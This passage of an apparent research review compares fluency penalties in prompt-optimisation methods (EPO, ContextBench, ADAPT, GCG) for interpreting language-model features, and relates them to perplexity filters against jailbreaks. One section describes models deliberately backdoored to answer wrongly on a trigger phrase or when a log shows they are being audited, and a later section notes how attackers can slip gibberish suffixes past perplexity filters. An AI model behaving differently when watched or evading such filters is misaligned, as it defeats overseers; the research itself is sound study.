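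The upper limit of 9 nats looks very generous compared with ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues measured an average of 3.7 nats for 12-token slices of ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the limit is almost five standard deviations above the average. The lower limit of 3 nats looks strict by the same measure, since about a quarter of ordinary slices would score below it if the scores followed a bell curve. The comparison is rough because ContextBench uses other models and often longer prompts. But longer text tends to score lower, which would make the upper limit even more generous and the lower one stricter.

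The upper limit matters a lot because ContextBench picks the strongest prompt in the permitted range. Activation usually rises along the frontier as fluency falls, so that prompt will often have a cross-entropy close to 9 nats. For example, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that lead to the word "dog". Of the seven prompts on the resulting frontier, the strongest below 9 nats is the sixth, at 8.8, which has code symbols scattered through it. A limit of 6 nats would have selected the fifth, which is mostly words.

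The lower limit also misses some repetitive prompts. Suppose a 36-token prompt consists of 12 tokens of gibberish, at 10 nats each, followed by two exact copies of them. If the repetition lets the reference model predict the copied tokens at an average of 0.5 nats, the whole prompt averages 3.7 nats, the same as ordinary text in Thompson and colleagues' measurements.

### What the human raters checked

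Graham and colleagues tested whether cross-entropy matches readers' judgments of fluency by having five people rate 80 sentences from the story tasks, 20 from each of four methods. The ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, for which a higher number also means more fluent text.

Eighty sentences are enough to establish that the correlation is high in this mixture of methods. If the figure was calculated from individual sentences, sampling error alone would put the true value between about 0.91 and 0.96. But mixing methods that differ greatly in fluency produces a high correlation almost automatically, because nearly any measure can separate well-formed sentences from jumbled tokens.

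The correlation could be 0.94 even if cross-entropy were useless for comparing two sentences from the same method. This would happen if 94% of the variation in both the ratings and the cross-entropies lay between the four methods, and the methods' averages fell on a straight line. The real data are unlikely to be that extreme, but Graham and colleagues don't report the correlation within any single method, which would show how well cross-entropy compares such sentences.

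ContextBench also doesn't give the correlation for sentences between 3 and 9 nats, the only range in which it compares prompts. Correlations usually shrink when the extremes are removed. The question that matters most for the benchmark, whether readers would notice the difference between a prompt at 5 nats and one at 8, is therefore still open.

The check offers little support for the lower limit either. The correlation is so high that sentences with lower cross-entropy nearly always read better in the sample. The sample can't have contained many sentences with low cross-entropy due to repetition, or the correlation would have been weaker. The raters also saw only sentences from stories, which have a context to fit into, whereas prompts for SAE latents can be lists, code or fragments.

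Graham and colleagues themselves acknowledge that cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of fluency, partly because it favours generic sentences.

### Letting a second model rewrite the prompt

EPO can get stuck when it changes only one token at a time, so Graham and colleagues built two variants in which a second model periodically changes many tokens at once.

In EPO-Assist, the second model is GPT-4o. Every 50 steps it receives EPO's current prompts, ranked by activation in the latent tasks, and writes new ones. Some are grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, and others test different guesses about what activates the latent. EPO then adds them to its population and continues editing. In the story tasks, GPT-4o is not given the target word, so it has to work from what EPO has found so far.

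EPO-Inpainting first calculates how much each token contributes to the activation. It freezes the tokens that contribute most, along with a few random ones that help keep the text grammatical, and LLaDA, a diffusion language model, fills in the rest. LLaDA was trained to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so unlike an ordinary language model it can fit new words to the text both before and after a gap. This variant needs a score for each token, which the story tasks don't provide, so Graham and colleagues used it only on latents.

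Neither variant adds much time to a run. An EPO step takes about a second on one graphics card. LLaDA is called every 15 steps and takes about half a second per call, while each GPT-4o call takes about seven seconds. Over 150 steps, LLaDA adds roughly 5 seconds and GPT-4o roughly 20.

The variants activate latents only slightly better than plain EPO. Within the permitted range, EPO-Assist beat it on about 57% of latents and EPO-Inpainting on about 60%. With around 100 latents, the first result is consistent with no difference, and the second barely rules it out.

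EPO-Assist has a clearer effect on fluency. These are the results for the story tasks, where the last column is the average gain in the target word's logit relative to the natural word's, counting only sentences in the range:

| Source of the sentence | Sentences | Share between 3 and 9 nats | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 940 | 40% | 1.80 |
| EPO-Assist | 2,112 | 76% | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o alone | 2,765 | 95% | 2.41 |
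| People | 67 | 100% | 1.78 |

EPO-Assist produced usable sentences almost twice as often as EPO, but they were no more effective. Of the three automatic methods, GPT-4o alone did best on both usability and effectiveness. It had the advantage of having the target word, which a capable writer can make likely with little need for access to the model's internals.

Applying the range can also reverse a ranking. When Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini in EPO-Assist, the overall effect on the target word was weaker. But more of the sentences fell between 3 and 9 nats, and within that range the GPT-4o mini version won 60% of the time.

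### EPO against GCG and real text

On SAE latents the order changes, and GPT-4o comes last. Within the range, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents. It beat the dataset passages that activate each latent most on 95.1%, or 95.9% according to an appendix. These results seem to cover only the 102 latents from Gemma. The table gives the median activation of each method's best prompt in the range, on a scale where the median for dataset passages is 1:

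| Method | Latents with a prompt in the range | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 2.81 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 2.72 |
| EPO | 101 | 2.40 |
| GCG | 80 | 1.44 |
| Dataset passages | 99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.77 |

GCG had no prompt in the permitted range for 22 latents, but EPO's 92.4% win rate probably doesn't include those as default wins. The rate matches 73 wins out of 79, and 79 is about the number of latents for which both methods had a usable prompt. EPO's lead therefore holds even where GCG produced a prompt that counts as fluent.

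GCG has no fluency penalty, yet for almost four-fifths of the latents at least one of its prompts had a cross-entropy below 9 nats. Each run started from real web text, and some of that text may have remained in the final prompts. Even so, the range is a weak test of readability, because it accepts so many prompts from a search that doesn't optimise for fluency.

GPT-4o's 27 missing latents probably have the opposite cause. It was instructed to write one or two natural sentences, and predictable sentences of that length can average less than 3 nats. If so, the lower limit excluded some of the most readable text in the comparison.

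GCG may also have had less computation than EPO. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as EPO with one prompt instead of eight, so if both methods tried the same number of replacements per prompt, EPO tested eight times as many candidates at every step. When Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six parallel prompts and set no limit on cross-entropy, GCG usually reached higher raw activation than EPO.

GCG beat EPO within ContextBench too when Graham and colleagues changed the target. The results above use a latent's highest activation on any token of the prompt. With the average over all tokens as the target, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, and it had prompts in the range for 98 latents instead of 80. Repetition may be part of the reason, since repeating an activating word both raises the average activation and lowers cross-entropy. Graham and colleagues consider the highest activation the better target.

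EPO's lead over dataset passages is harder to explain by the choice of target, but the upper limit on cross-entropy may account for some of it. When Thompson and colleagues counted only prompts below 6 nats, real text did slightly better than EPO at aligning a model's activations with random directions. SAE latents are a different kind of target, so the two results don't contradict each other. Splitting the ContextBench results at 6 nats would show how much of EPO's advantage comes from text that few people would write.

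### A published description that was wrong

The dataset passages came from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents with short descriptions of what each seems to respond to. GPT-4o received each latent's description and passages and wrote text to match. This also tests the description, because text written to fit an accurate description should activate the latent strongly.

For one latent, however, GPT-4o's prompts followed the description but activated the latent weakly, while EPO and its variants found prompts with much higher activations. The latent turned out to respond mostly to the number "1". The description had misled GPT-4o, and EPO avoided the mistake because it did not use the description.

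In another case, the passages were too narrow. They suggested a latent for present-day celebrities because nearly all the famous people in them were recent, but EPO's prompts activated it more strongly by referring to famous people from the past. A researcher who had only the passages could not have told whether the latent responds to fame in general or only to recent fame.

These are the paper's most persuasive results for anyone who wants to use optimised prompts to understand a model, and they depend little on where the fluency limits lie. The prompts were useful because they shared a recognisable element that a person could check. However, Graham and colleagues chose the two cases as illustrations and don't report how often EPO corrected a description or how often it suggested a wrong one.

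### How the search games the objective

A search games its objective when it raises the score in a way that defeats the researcher's purpose. In the story tasks, the researcher wants to change what happens in the story so that the target word becomes a natural ending, but the objective only measures how likely the word is.

The simplest trick is to put the target word into the rewritten sentence, since language models tend to repeat words they have just seen. EPO did this in eight of 20 sampled stories. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%, but the trick is clearly common. Thompson and colleagues had banned the target word to prevent this.

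Banning the target word would not have prevented a stranger case, in which a politician proposes a healthcare plan and economists find it either "rash" or "sound". The target was "rash", and EPO produced a nonsensical sentence that mentions shingles, a fever and a headache. Shingles causes a rash, so the word became more likely in its medical sense, although the story needs an adjective meaning reckless. The search had found a real association in the model, but it was unrelated to the model's evaluation of healthcare plans.

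Some tricks are harder to classify. In a story about home security, EPO added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the model's prediction changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". Adding "however" is an easy way to reverse a story's direction, but people also use the word this way.

Graham and colleagues don't treat every shortcut as a failure. If a latent responds to a particular word rather than to the idea behind it, a prompt that exploits this reveals something true about the latent. They inspect prompts by hand to separate informative shortcuts from useless ones, and say that the limits on cross-entropy help remove the useless ones.

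The cross-entropy limits exclude only some of the unwanted solutions, because inserting the target word doesn't necessarily make a sentence less fluent. EPO-Assist's version of the healthcare story, for example, was a grammatical sentence in which critics call the proposals "rash and thoughtless". It reads far better than the sentence about shingles but is no closer to what the task was meant to find.

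### Looking for planted triggers

In the last group of tasks, the phrase to be found is known in advance. Graham and colleagues trained three copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a particular phrase appears: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then used EPO to search for text that makes the model answer wrongly, and tested whether it would find the phrase.

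EPO recovered the one-word trigger in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, a difference of one or two successes on samples of 50 prompts. Neither method recovered any of the longer triggers. Graham and colleagues suggest that a search that replaces one token at a time gets no reward until the whole phrase is in place, so it has no signal to guide it from the first word to the second.

EPO often made the model answer wrongly without the trigger. It sometimes placed a new question before the original one, so the model's answer no longer fitted, or told the model to do something else, such as listing the letters of the alphabet. These prompts satisfy the objective because the answer is wrong, but someone looking for a hidden trigger would learn nothing about it from them.

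Another model gave wrong answers whenever a system log indicated that somebody was auditing it. Searching for prompts that caused wrong answers never produced text that resembled this trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect the trigger from the model's internal activations, and used the classifier's output as the search target instead. The resulting prompts contained words such as "auditing" and "OSHA", the American workplace safety agency, but were still far from fluent. Training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an investigator would not normally have.

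Methods that work on activations instead of tokens can have the same difficulty. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers by learning steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations) and comparing them with SAE latents. They reconstructed the triggers in toy models but not in more realistic settings.

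## ADAPT: does a fluency penalty make prompts easier to interpret?

EPO and ContextBench both assume that a fluent prompt tells a researcher more about a feature than gibberish does. Cardoso and colleagues tested this assumption in February 2026. They distinguish two ways a fluency penalty might help. It might improve the search by steering it away from gibberish where it gets stuck, so that the final prompt activates the feature more strongly. Or it might make the result easier to interpret by ruling out prompts that activate the feature but contain nothing recognisable. A penalty could do one without the other, since a prompt with lower activation may still be clearer.

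When Thompson and colleagues introduced EPO, they suggested that using several penalty weights at once made prompts readable and helped the search escape local optima.

Cardoso and colleagues had a reason to doubt that fluency matters much here. An attack on a chatbot can succeed through several mechanisms inside the model, but a search aimed at an SAE latent specifies exactly what has to activate. If a jumble of tokens activates the latent strongly, it probably contains whatever the latent responds to. The argument is weaker at low activations because latents overlap, so text that suits one can partly activate another.

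### How ADAPT works

The same paper introduces a search method called ADAPT. It starts with a beam search, which grows many prompts one token at a time and keeps only the best. The search begins with single tokens and adds tokens that the model considers likely. It can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt, because ADAPT measures the latent's activation at the last token. If the search could only append, then for a latent that responds to a single word, it would keep repeating that word and never improve the text before it.

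The main search then runs for 25 rounds. About half the time, it replaces a token using GCG's gradient-based method. Otherwise, it draws the replacement from the model's predictions for the token's position, which can find good tokens that the gradients rank too low.

ADAPT keeps its prompts in three groups, each started from a separate beam search. Every group has two guaranteed places, so an early success in one group can't displace the others. The researcher also gets several independent prompts for the same latent, whereas EPO tends to return variations on one prompt.

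The fluency penalty differs from EPO's in two ways. It grows during the run, and it applies only above a chosen cross-entropy threshold τ. In round i, a prompt t with activation f(t) and cross-entropy H(t) scores

$$f(t) - \lambda_i \max(0,\; H(t)-\tau), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-s(i-m)}}$$

Here m is the round in which the penalty rises fastest, and s sets how sudden the rise is. Cardoso and colleagues used a maximum weight of 3. If m were 15 and s were 0.5, the weight would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search could therefore prioritise strong activation early and improve fluency later. If τ were 6 nats, making a prompt at 5 nats more fluent would not improve its score. ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, so the penalty affects which prompts survive but not the final choice among them.

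Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG and EPO on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and than EPO on 78.6%. These comparisons do not account for fluency.

### Does the penalty help the search?

A fluency penalty can raise the final activation only by getting an imperfect search past prompts where it would otherwise have stopped. A perfect search would find the prompt with the highest activation without a penalty, so adding one could not raise the activation further.

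To test for this, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 latents with a constant fluency penalty, using weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. They chose the latents from the last three of the six layers and favoured those that had been hard for GCG. A latent's hardness is its highest activation in real text divided by the average activation GCG reached over all its prompts and rounds, so a latent on which GCG averaged half the real-text maximum has a hardness of 2.

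Larger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set. This is more convincing because the latents chosen were ones on which GCG without a penalty had often got stuck, so a penalty had plenty of room to help.

The test applied the penalty only in GCG, with one constant weight. Cardoso and colleagues point out that it provides little evidence about ADAPT's own penalty, which is close to zero early in the run. It also doesn't refute what Thompson and colleagues suggested about EPO, which, unlike GCG with a constant weight, lets a prompt found under a strong penalty later compete for a place under a weak one.

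### Why a fluency term helped in FluentPrompt

An earlier experiment had given the opposite result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, searched for short prompts that help GPT-2 classify text when placed before it. Two tasks were to judge whether film reviews and Amazon product reviews are positive or negative, and the third was to identify the topic of a news story. Their method, FluentPrompt, adjusts the tokens' vectors using gradients plus some random noise, and after each step moves every vector to that of the nearest real token. It minimises

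$$-\lambda_{\text{task}}\ln p(\text{correct label}) - \lambda_{\text{fluency}}\ln p(\text{prompt})$$

with the two weights adding up to 1. A fluency weight of only 0.003 lowered the prompts' log perplexity by about 4 to 5 nats and raised accuracy on all three tasks.

The gains were less clear in the version published a year later, in which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) used more runs and reported both the average and the best prompt. The table gives accuracy without and then with the fluency term:

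| Task | 2022 version | 2023 version, average prompt | 2023 version, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6%, 88.9% | 85.0%, 87.5% | 90.5%, 90.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 75.3%, 86.4% | 83.4%, 85.2% | 87.0%, 88.2% |
| News topics | 74.6%, 76.4% | 69.7%, 73.3% | 80.5%, 79.5% |

The 11-point gain on Amazon reviews shrank to less than two points. The large gain in the 2022 version mostly reflected a poor baseline, because the prompts found without the fluency term did slightly worse on this task than using no prompt, which scored 75.8%. The best prompt got slightly worse on two of the three tasks.

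The 2023 comparison also mixes two effects, because its baseline lacks both the random noise and the fluency term. In a separate test in the 2022 version, noise alone changed average accuracy by −1.0, 0.3 and 2.5 points on the three tasks. The noise may therefore account for much of the 3.6-point gain on news topics. Shi and colleagues also picked the best of several fluency weights, which favours the penalised prompts a little.

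Even so, the average prompt improved on every task, which differs from the result of the latent experiment. One plausible reason is that a classification prompt has to work on texts that the search never used. A fluency term might stop the search from choosing odd strings that suit only the training examples. A prompt for a latent doesn't have to generalise, because the search optimises the same activation that is then measured.

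The targets also differ in how many solutions they allow. Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts tend to mention the subject of the task and to counteract the model's preference for some labels over others. One of their prompts for film reviews consists mainly of the word "disappointing", which may offset a tendency to answer "positive". Many strings can do this, and some of them are fluent. A latent, however, may respond strongly to only a few tokens, and a fluency penalty makes those tokens harder to find if they are improbable.

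FluentPrompt also shows that prompts can become more fluent and still be far from natural text. In the 2023 version, its prompts averaged between 9.3 and 10.9 nats, above the upper limit of ContextBench's accepted range. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would score any text at 10.8 nats. Some individual prompts were far more fluent. The phrase *Kubrick, "The Shining*, used as a prompt for film reviews, had a perplexity of 13.1 and gave 87.5% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for a gibberish prompt. But it isn't an instruction to classify anything, and Shi and colleagues found no prompts that were.

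A fluency term doesn't reliably help with classification either. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for low perplexity to a different search method and tested it on the same film reviews with a smaller version of GPT-2. Accuracy fell from 81% to 71% with five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% with 15-token prompts. One of the longer prompts repeated "Manager" nine times in a row. Patel and colleagues report that the prompts used more common words but remained largely unrelated to the task.

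*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searched for questions that would lead a small Llama model to a given answer. Plain GCG found ten-token prompts that often made the answer much more probable than the original question did. Adding a fluency penalty removed this advantage, as expected if the penalty restricts the search, but the prompts were still noticeably less fluent than real questions. The researchers got more fluent prompts by starting from a plausible question and making random edits, accepting or rejecting each according to how probable it made the question and answer together. The starting point and the kinds of edit a search allows may therefore affect fluency as much as a penalty does.

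### What the raters found

Lower activation would be acceptable if the prompts became easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested this with three raters, one of them an author. The raters judged prompts for 60 latents. These were the 50 from the previous test, plus ten for which the search had exceeded the highest activation in real text. For each latent, they saw three prompts in random order, one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. They also saw the authors' explanation of the latent and the passages of real text that activate it most.

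They rated each prompt on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No recognisable pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | Pattern understandable with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | Pattern clearly present, but different from the examples, for instance in another language |
| 5 | Pattern obvious and a close match to the examples |

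The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require at least 0.667, so the individual ratings are somewhat noisy. Averaging over three raters and 60 latents removes some of the noise.

Adding the penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. It seemed to make very high and very low ratings slightly less common without changing the average. The test was probably large enough to detect a big improvement. If the difference between the two prompts' ratings had a standard deviation of one point across latents, 60 latents would be enough to detect an average improvement of about a quarter of a point, but a smaller one could have been missed.

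A more serious problem is that the penalty may have been too weak to change the prompts much. Most of the rated latents came from later layers, where activations are typically larger. Suppose a latent's maximum activation on real text is 60. With a weight of 1, cutting a prompt's cross-entropy from 10 nats to 5 improves the objective only as much as 5 extra units of activation, about 8% of that maximum. Cardoso and colleagues don't report how much more fluent the penalised prompts were. If they were still gibberish, the result is weak evidence about whether readable prompts are more informative. Ratings at weights of 3 and 9 would help settle this.

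Ten-token prompts are also too short for fluency to help much. A reader might need several sentences to recognise a latent that responds to the theme of a whole paragraph, and grammar might matter more in text that long. All the latents came from one model, so the result may not hold for others.

Activation was a much better guide to interpretability. For plain GCG, its correlation with the ratings was 0.645, and nearly all the prompts that activated a latent more than any real text did were interpretable. The ten latents added for their high activation probably strengthened the correlation. The correlation also compares different latents, and one that responds to a common word may be easier both to activate and to recognise than one that responds to a subtle property of the text. It therefore doesn't prove that raising a particular latent's activation would make its prompt clearer.

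ADAPT's results fit that idea better, since its prompts for the same 60 latents were rated significantly higher than GCG's. But besides its own penalty, ADAPT has a different starting procedure, a second kind of replacement, separate groups and more prompts. Two of these changes also favour fluent text, because the initial beam search builds prompts from tokens with high probability under the model, and half of the later replacements come from the model's predictions. Running ADAPT without the penalty would show whether the penalty contributes anything. The higher ratings can't show that fluency is unimportant, because the beam search and the predicted replacements may have made the prompts more fluent.

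The scale measures whether people can see a pattern they already know about. The raters were given the explanation, while a researcher studying an unfamiliar latent would have to guess the pattern, and might find a sentence much more helpful than fragments. Prompts also get the top rating only if they match the examples from real text. In ContextBench, optimised prompts were most useful when they contradicted the published description of a latent, and such a prompt could get a low rating on this scale. A better test would show people only the prompts, ask them what the latent responds to, and check their guesses on new text.

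Another of ADAPT's prompts is a jumble of words but can still be interpreted. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that would activate two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets. The prompt they found contains "Stark magnet", so anyone who knows that Tony Stark is a Marvel character can recognise both subjects.

### Why GCG beats EPO here but not in ContextBench

In the ADAPT benchmark, GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of latents. In ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Both used SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, but the two comparisons had little else in common:

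| | ADAPT benchmark | ContextBench |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts count | All | Those between 3 and 9 nats |
| GCG | Six independent prompts, best one counts | One prompt in each of three runs |
| EPO | Six prompts on one frontier | Eight prompts on a frontier in each of three runs |
| Prompt length | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO | 36 tokens |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| Layers | 3 to 25 | 15 and above |

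ContextBench's fluency requirement can't fully explain why EPO did better there than GCG. The requirement does favour EPO, which optimises for fluency while GCG doesn't, and only 124 of GCG's 306 prompts fell in the permitted range. But when Graham and colleagues counted every prompt regardless of fluency, EPO's still had the higher average activation, at 3.33 times the maximum in real text compared with 2.18 for GCG's. EPO's average was higher even though it included the fluent, weaker prompts on its frontiers.

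The number of independent attempts probably matters more. As Cardoso and colleagues explain, EPO's prompts quickly become small variations on a single prompt, so a run resembles one GCG search with extra effort spent on fluent versions of its result. GCG's six prompts stay separate, and only one of them has to succeed.

A rough calculation suggests that the two results are compatible, because an EPO run's frontier of six prompts can be better than one GCG prompt but worse than the best of six. If an EPO run were only as good as one GCG prompt, the best of six GCG prompts would win six times out of seven, or 86% of the time. GCG's actual 63.2% would be expected if an EPO run were as good as the best of about three and a half GCG prompts. In ContextBench, each EPO run competed with a single GCG prompt. By the same estimate, EPO would win about 78% of the time without a fluency requirement,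 and the requirement would increase its lead by excluding many of GCG's prompts. This calculation treats every run as an independent draw and ignores the other differences between the benchmarks.

Prompt length may also have helped EPO in ContextBench. The fluency penalty uses average cross-entropy, so at the same weight, an improbable but strongly activating token adds only about a quarter as much to the penalty in a 36-token prompt as in a ten-token one. The choice of layers probably favoured GCG in the ADAPT benchmark. GCG did best in the early layers, which ContextBench left out, whereas half the latents in the ADAPT benchmark came from layers 3, 7 and 11.

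## The two uses on one scale

Papers on filters usually state their limits as perplexities, while the interpretability papers state theirs as cross-entropy in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so adding about 0.7 nats doubles the perplexity, and adding about 2.3 nats multiplies it by ten.

| Limit | Nats | Perplexity | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score that ContextBench accepts | 3 | 20 | The model under study |
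| Lower threshold tried by Alon and Kamfonas | 5.99 | 400 | GPT-2 |
| Limit of ordinary 12-token text for Thompson and colleagues | 6 | 403 | Pythia-12B |
| Higher threshold tried by Alon and Kamfonas | 6.91 | 1,000 | GPT-2 |
| NVIDIA's threshold for the beginning or end of a prompt | 7.52 | 1,846 | Large GPT-2 |
| Windowed filter tested by Boreiko and colleagues | 8.52 | 5,000 | Llama 2 7B |
| Highest score that ContextBench accepts | 9 | 8,103 | The model under study |
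| Token-pair filter built by Boreiko and colleagues | 10.55 | 38,276 | Counts of token pairs |

The limits of 400 and 403 are close only by coincidence. One is a threshold for whole prompts, and the other comes from the spread of perplexity scores among short slices of the Pile.

Measured in nats, half of ContextBench's range lies above a perplexity of 400, and about a third lies above 1,000. A prompt at 8 nats counts as fluent in ContextBench, but its perplexity is 2,981, so a filter with either GPT-2 threshold would reject it. A prompt at 2.5 nats has a perplexity of 12 and passes both filters, but it falls below ContextBench's range.

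### Prompts that one standard accepts and another rejects

Here are the seven prompts that EPO found for making Pythia-12B predict "dog", judged by the two GPT-2 thresholds and by ContextBench's range:

| Prompt | Perplexity | Nats | Threshold of 400 | Threshold of 1,000 | ContextBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in "startle a" | 72 | 4.28 | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| Ending in "startle your" | 91 | 4.51 | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
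| Ending in "rile your" | 94 | 4.54 | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 208 | 5.34 | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" | 341 | 5.83 | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| "canine not running", with code symbols | 6,718 | 8.81 | Fails | Fails | Accepted |
| "canine reading", then fragments and symbols | 18,840 | 9.84 | Fails | Fails | Rejected |

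The prompt with a perplexity of 341 passes every test in the table, but a reader can pick out the word "canine" and would struggle to say what the text means. The prompt at 6,718 is even harder to read, yet ContextBench would accept it, even though its perplexity is nearly seven times the higher filter threshold.

ContextBench would also select this prompt as the strongest in its range. Thompson and colleagues published frontiers for three words and six single neurons, and for all nine targets, the strongest prompt between 3 and 9 nats has a perplexity above 1,000. The table compares each of these prompts with the target's strongest prompt below 1,000. The scores are logit differences for the words and activations for the neurons.

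| Target | Strongest between 3 and 9 nats | Its perplexity | Strongest below 1,000 | Its perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 4.57 | 6,718 | 3.59 | 341 |
| "AI" | 3.98 | 1,858 | 3.09 | 175 |
| "grand" | 4.87 | 1,481 | 4.50 | 411 |
| Layer 2 neuron | 5.89 | 2,057 | 4.71 | 549 |
| Layer 7 neuron | 3.41 | 3,100 | 2.54 | 233 |
| Layer 12 neuron | 6.75 | 5,928 | 6.00 | 642 |
| Layer 17 neuron | 3.62 | 7,854 | 3.18 | 148 |
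| Layer 22 neuron | 5.41 | 1,666 | 5.18 | 543 |
| Layer 27 neuron | 4.59 | 1,559 | 3.30 | 101 |

Keeping perplexity below 1,000 reduces the neurons' activation by between 4% and 28%, but it can make the prompt much easier to read. For layer 17, the prompt with a perplexity of 7,854 is a jumble of broadcasters' names and fragments, while the one with a perplexity of 148 contains the phrase "is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or".

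ContextBench's prompts vary just as widely. Graham and colleagues report that, in the story tasks, EPO-Assist sentences averaged 8.46 nats when rewritten by GPT-4o and 5.38 nats when rewritten by GPT-4o mini. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 4,700 and 217, which fall on opposite sides of both GPT-2 thresholds.

These comparisons illustrate the scale but don't measure what a real filter would do. Pythia-12B produced the scores in both tables, whereas the thresholds of 400 and 1,000 are for GPT-2, which has a different tokeniser. EPO lowered the prompts' cross-entropy under Pythia specifically, so GPT-2 would probably give them higher scores. These prompts are also shorter, with 12 tokens compared with about 40 in a typical GCG prompt and 36 in ContextBench's prompts for SAE latents.

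Changing the reference model alone can move a limit by two nats. Both filters from Boreiko and colleagues let through 99.9% of benign text, although one perplexity limit is almost eight times the other.

A better common scale would be the share of ordinary text of the same length that each threshold rejects. If the log-perplexity of 12-token slices of the Pile under Pythia followed a bell curve, a perplexity threshold of 400 would reject about 2% of the slices and a threshold of 1,000 about 0.2%.

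### An improbable sentence that anyone can read

The "dog" prompt at 341 is fairly probable but hard to read. A sentence can also be improbable and easy to read, as Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, show with three short film reviews scored by GPT-2:

| Review | Perplexity | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| "This film is good" | 137 | 4.92 |
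| "This film is bad" | 237 | 5.47 |
| "This film is goodd" | 1,045 | 6.95 |

The typo adds two nats without changing the meaning, whereas replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning and adds only about half a nat. The reference model is the right one this time, but both GPT-2 thresholds would still reject the misspelt review.

A single letter probably accounts for nearly all of the increase. If GPT-2 splits "goodd" into "good" and a stray "d", and leaves the first word of the review unscored, then the "d" contributes about 13 nats, a probability of around two in a million. That greatly raises the average for a four-word sentence. In ordinary prose of 50 tokens, the same letter would raise perplexity by only about 20%.

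Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the example to warn against using perplexity to judge whether a reader would notice an attack. Their own attack, Charmer, makes a text classifier give the wrong answer by changing a few characters. It succeeded against a BERT-based classifier on every film review and 98.5% of news articles. The altered reviews had an average perplexity of 569 and the altered articles only 161, probably because the articles are longer, so a few typos raise their perplexity less. A threshold of 400 would therefore tend to catch the reviews and miss the articles.

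Attacks that replace whole words usually produce lower perplexity, but they can change what the text says. One of them, TextGrad, averaged a perplexity of 335 on the film reviews. Its developers reported that 56.5% of their attacks changed the sentence's meaning.

### How the uses differ

A filter applies a cut-off to text that somebody else wrote. With a perplexity threshold of 400, it accepts prompts at 50 and 350 and rejects one at 401. A fluency penalty applies to text that the researcher's own search is still changing, and a drop from 9 nats to 8 reduces it as much as a drop from 4 to 3. This makes sense because a filter must accept or reject one fixed prompt, while a search has many candidates to rank.

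Researchers in both areas have nevertheless used both cut-offs and penalties. ContextBench applies cut-offs to finished prompts, and ADAPT penalises cross-entropy only above a chosen threshold. In their adaptive test, Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to the attacker's objective, although the attacker only needed to keep perplexity below a cut-off.

Attackers and feature searches also exploit weaknesses in the score in different ways. An attacker who knows about a filter can change the whole approach, for example by surrounding a gibberish suffix with ordinary prose, while a feature search can make only the changes to the prompt that the researcher has allowed. The researcher can then inspect the results and correct the objective, as Thompson and colleagues did by banning the target word, whereas a security team may never learn which prompts got past its filter.

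Attackers can usually spend longer on each search too. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a jailbreak can be worth hours of computation because it works in many contexts, whereas feature visualisation requires a separate search for each latent. Their searches took about 80 seconds each.

A jailbreak filter normally sets only an upper limit on perplexity, because many legitimate prompts have very low perplexity. ContextBench adds a lower limit to exclude repetition. This limit may also remove a good, predictable sentence, but the researcher still has other prompts to examine. A jailbreak filter with the same limit would block users who had pasted in a well-written document.

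For a security team, the main drawback of a strict perplexity threshold is that it blocks legitimate requests. Alon and Kamfonas say the right balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on how harmful each would be, what mix of prompts the service receives, and how well the chatbot resists attacks on its own. A service whose users write mostly English prose could use a stricter threshold than one whose users often send code or short phrases.

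For an interpretability researcher, a perplexity limit can remove a prompt that would have revealed something about the feature. Thompson and colleagues list 14 prompts for the "example" neuron. A limit of 6 nats would remove seven of them, including all five with an activation above 8. One of the seven contains "ejemplo" and scores 9.66 nats, so even ContextBench would exclude it. Without that prompt, a researcher would still learn that the neuron responds to examples but might not realise that it also does so in Spanish.

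Prompts excluded for poor readability are easy to recover, unlike users' rejected requests, because the researcher can keep the full frontier and read the improbable prompts after the fluent ones.

### Choosing a reference model

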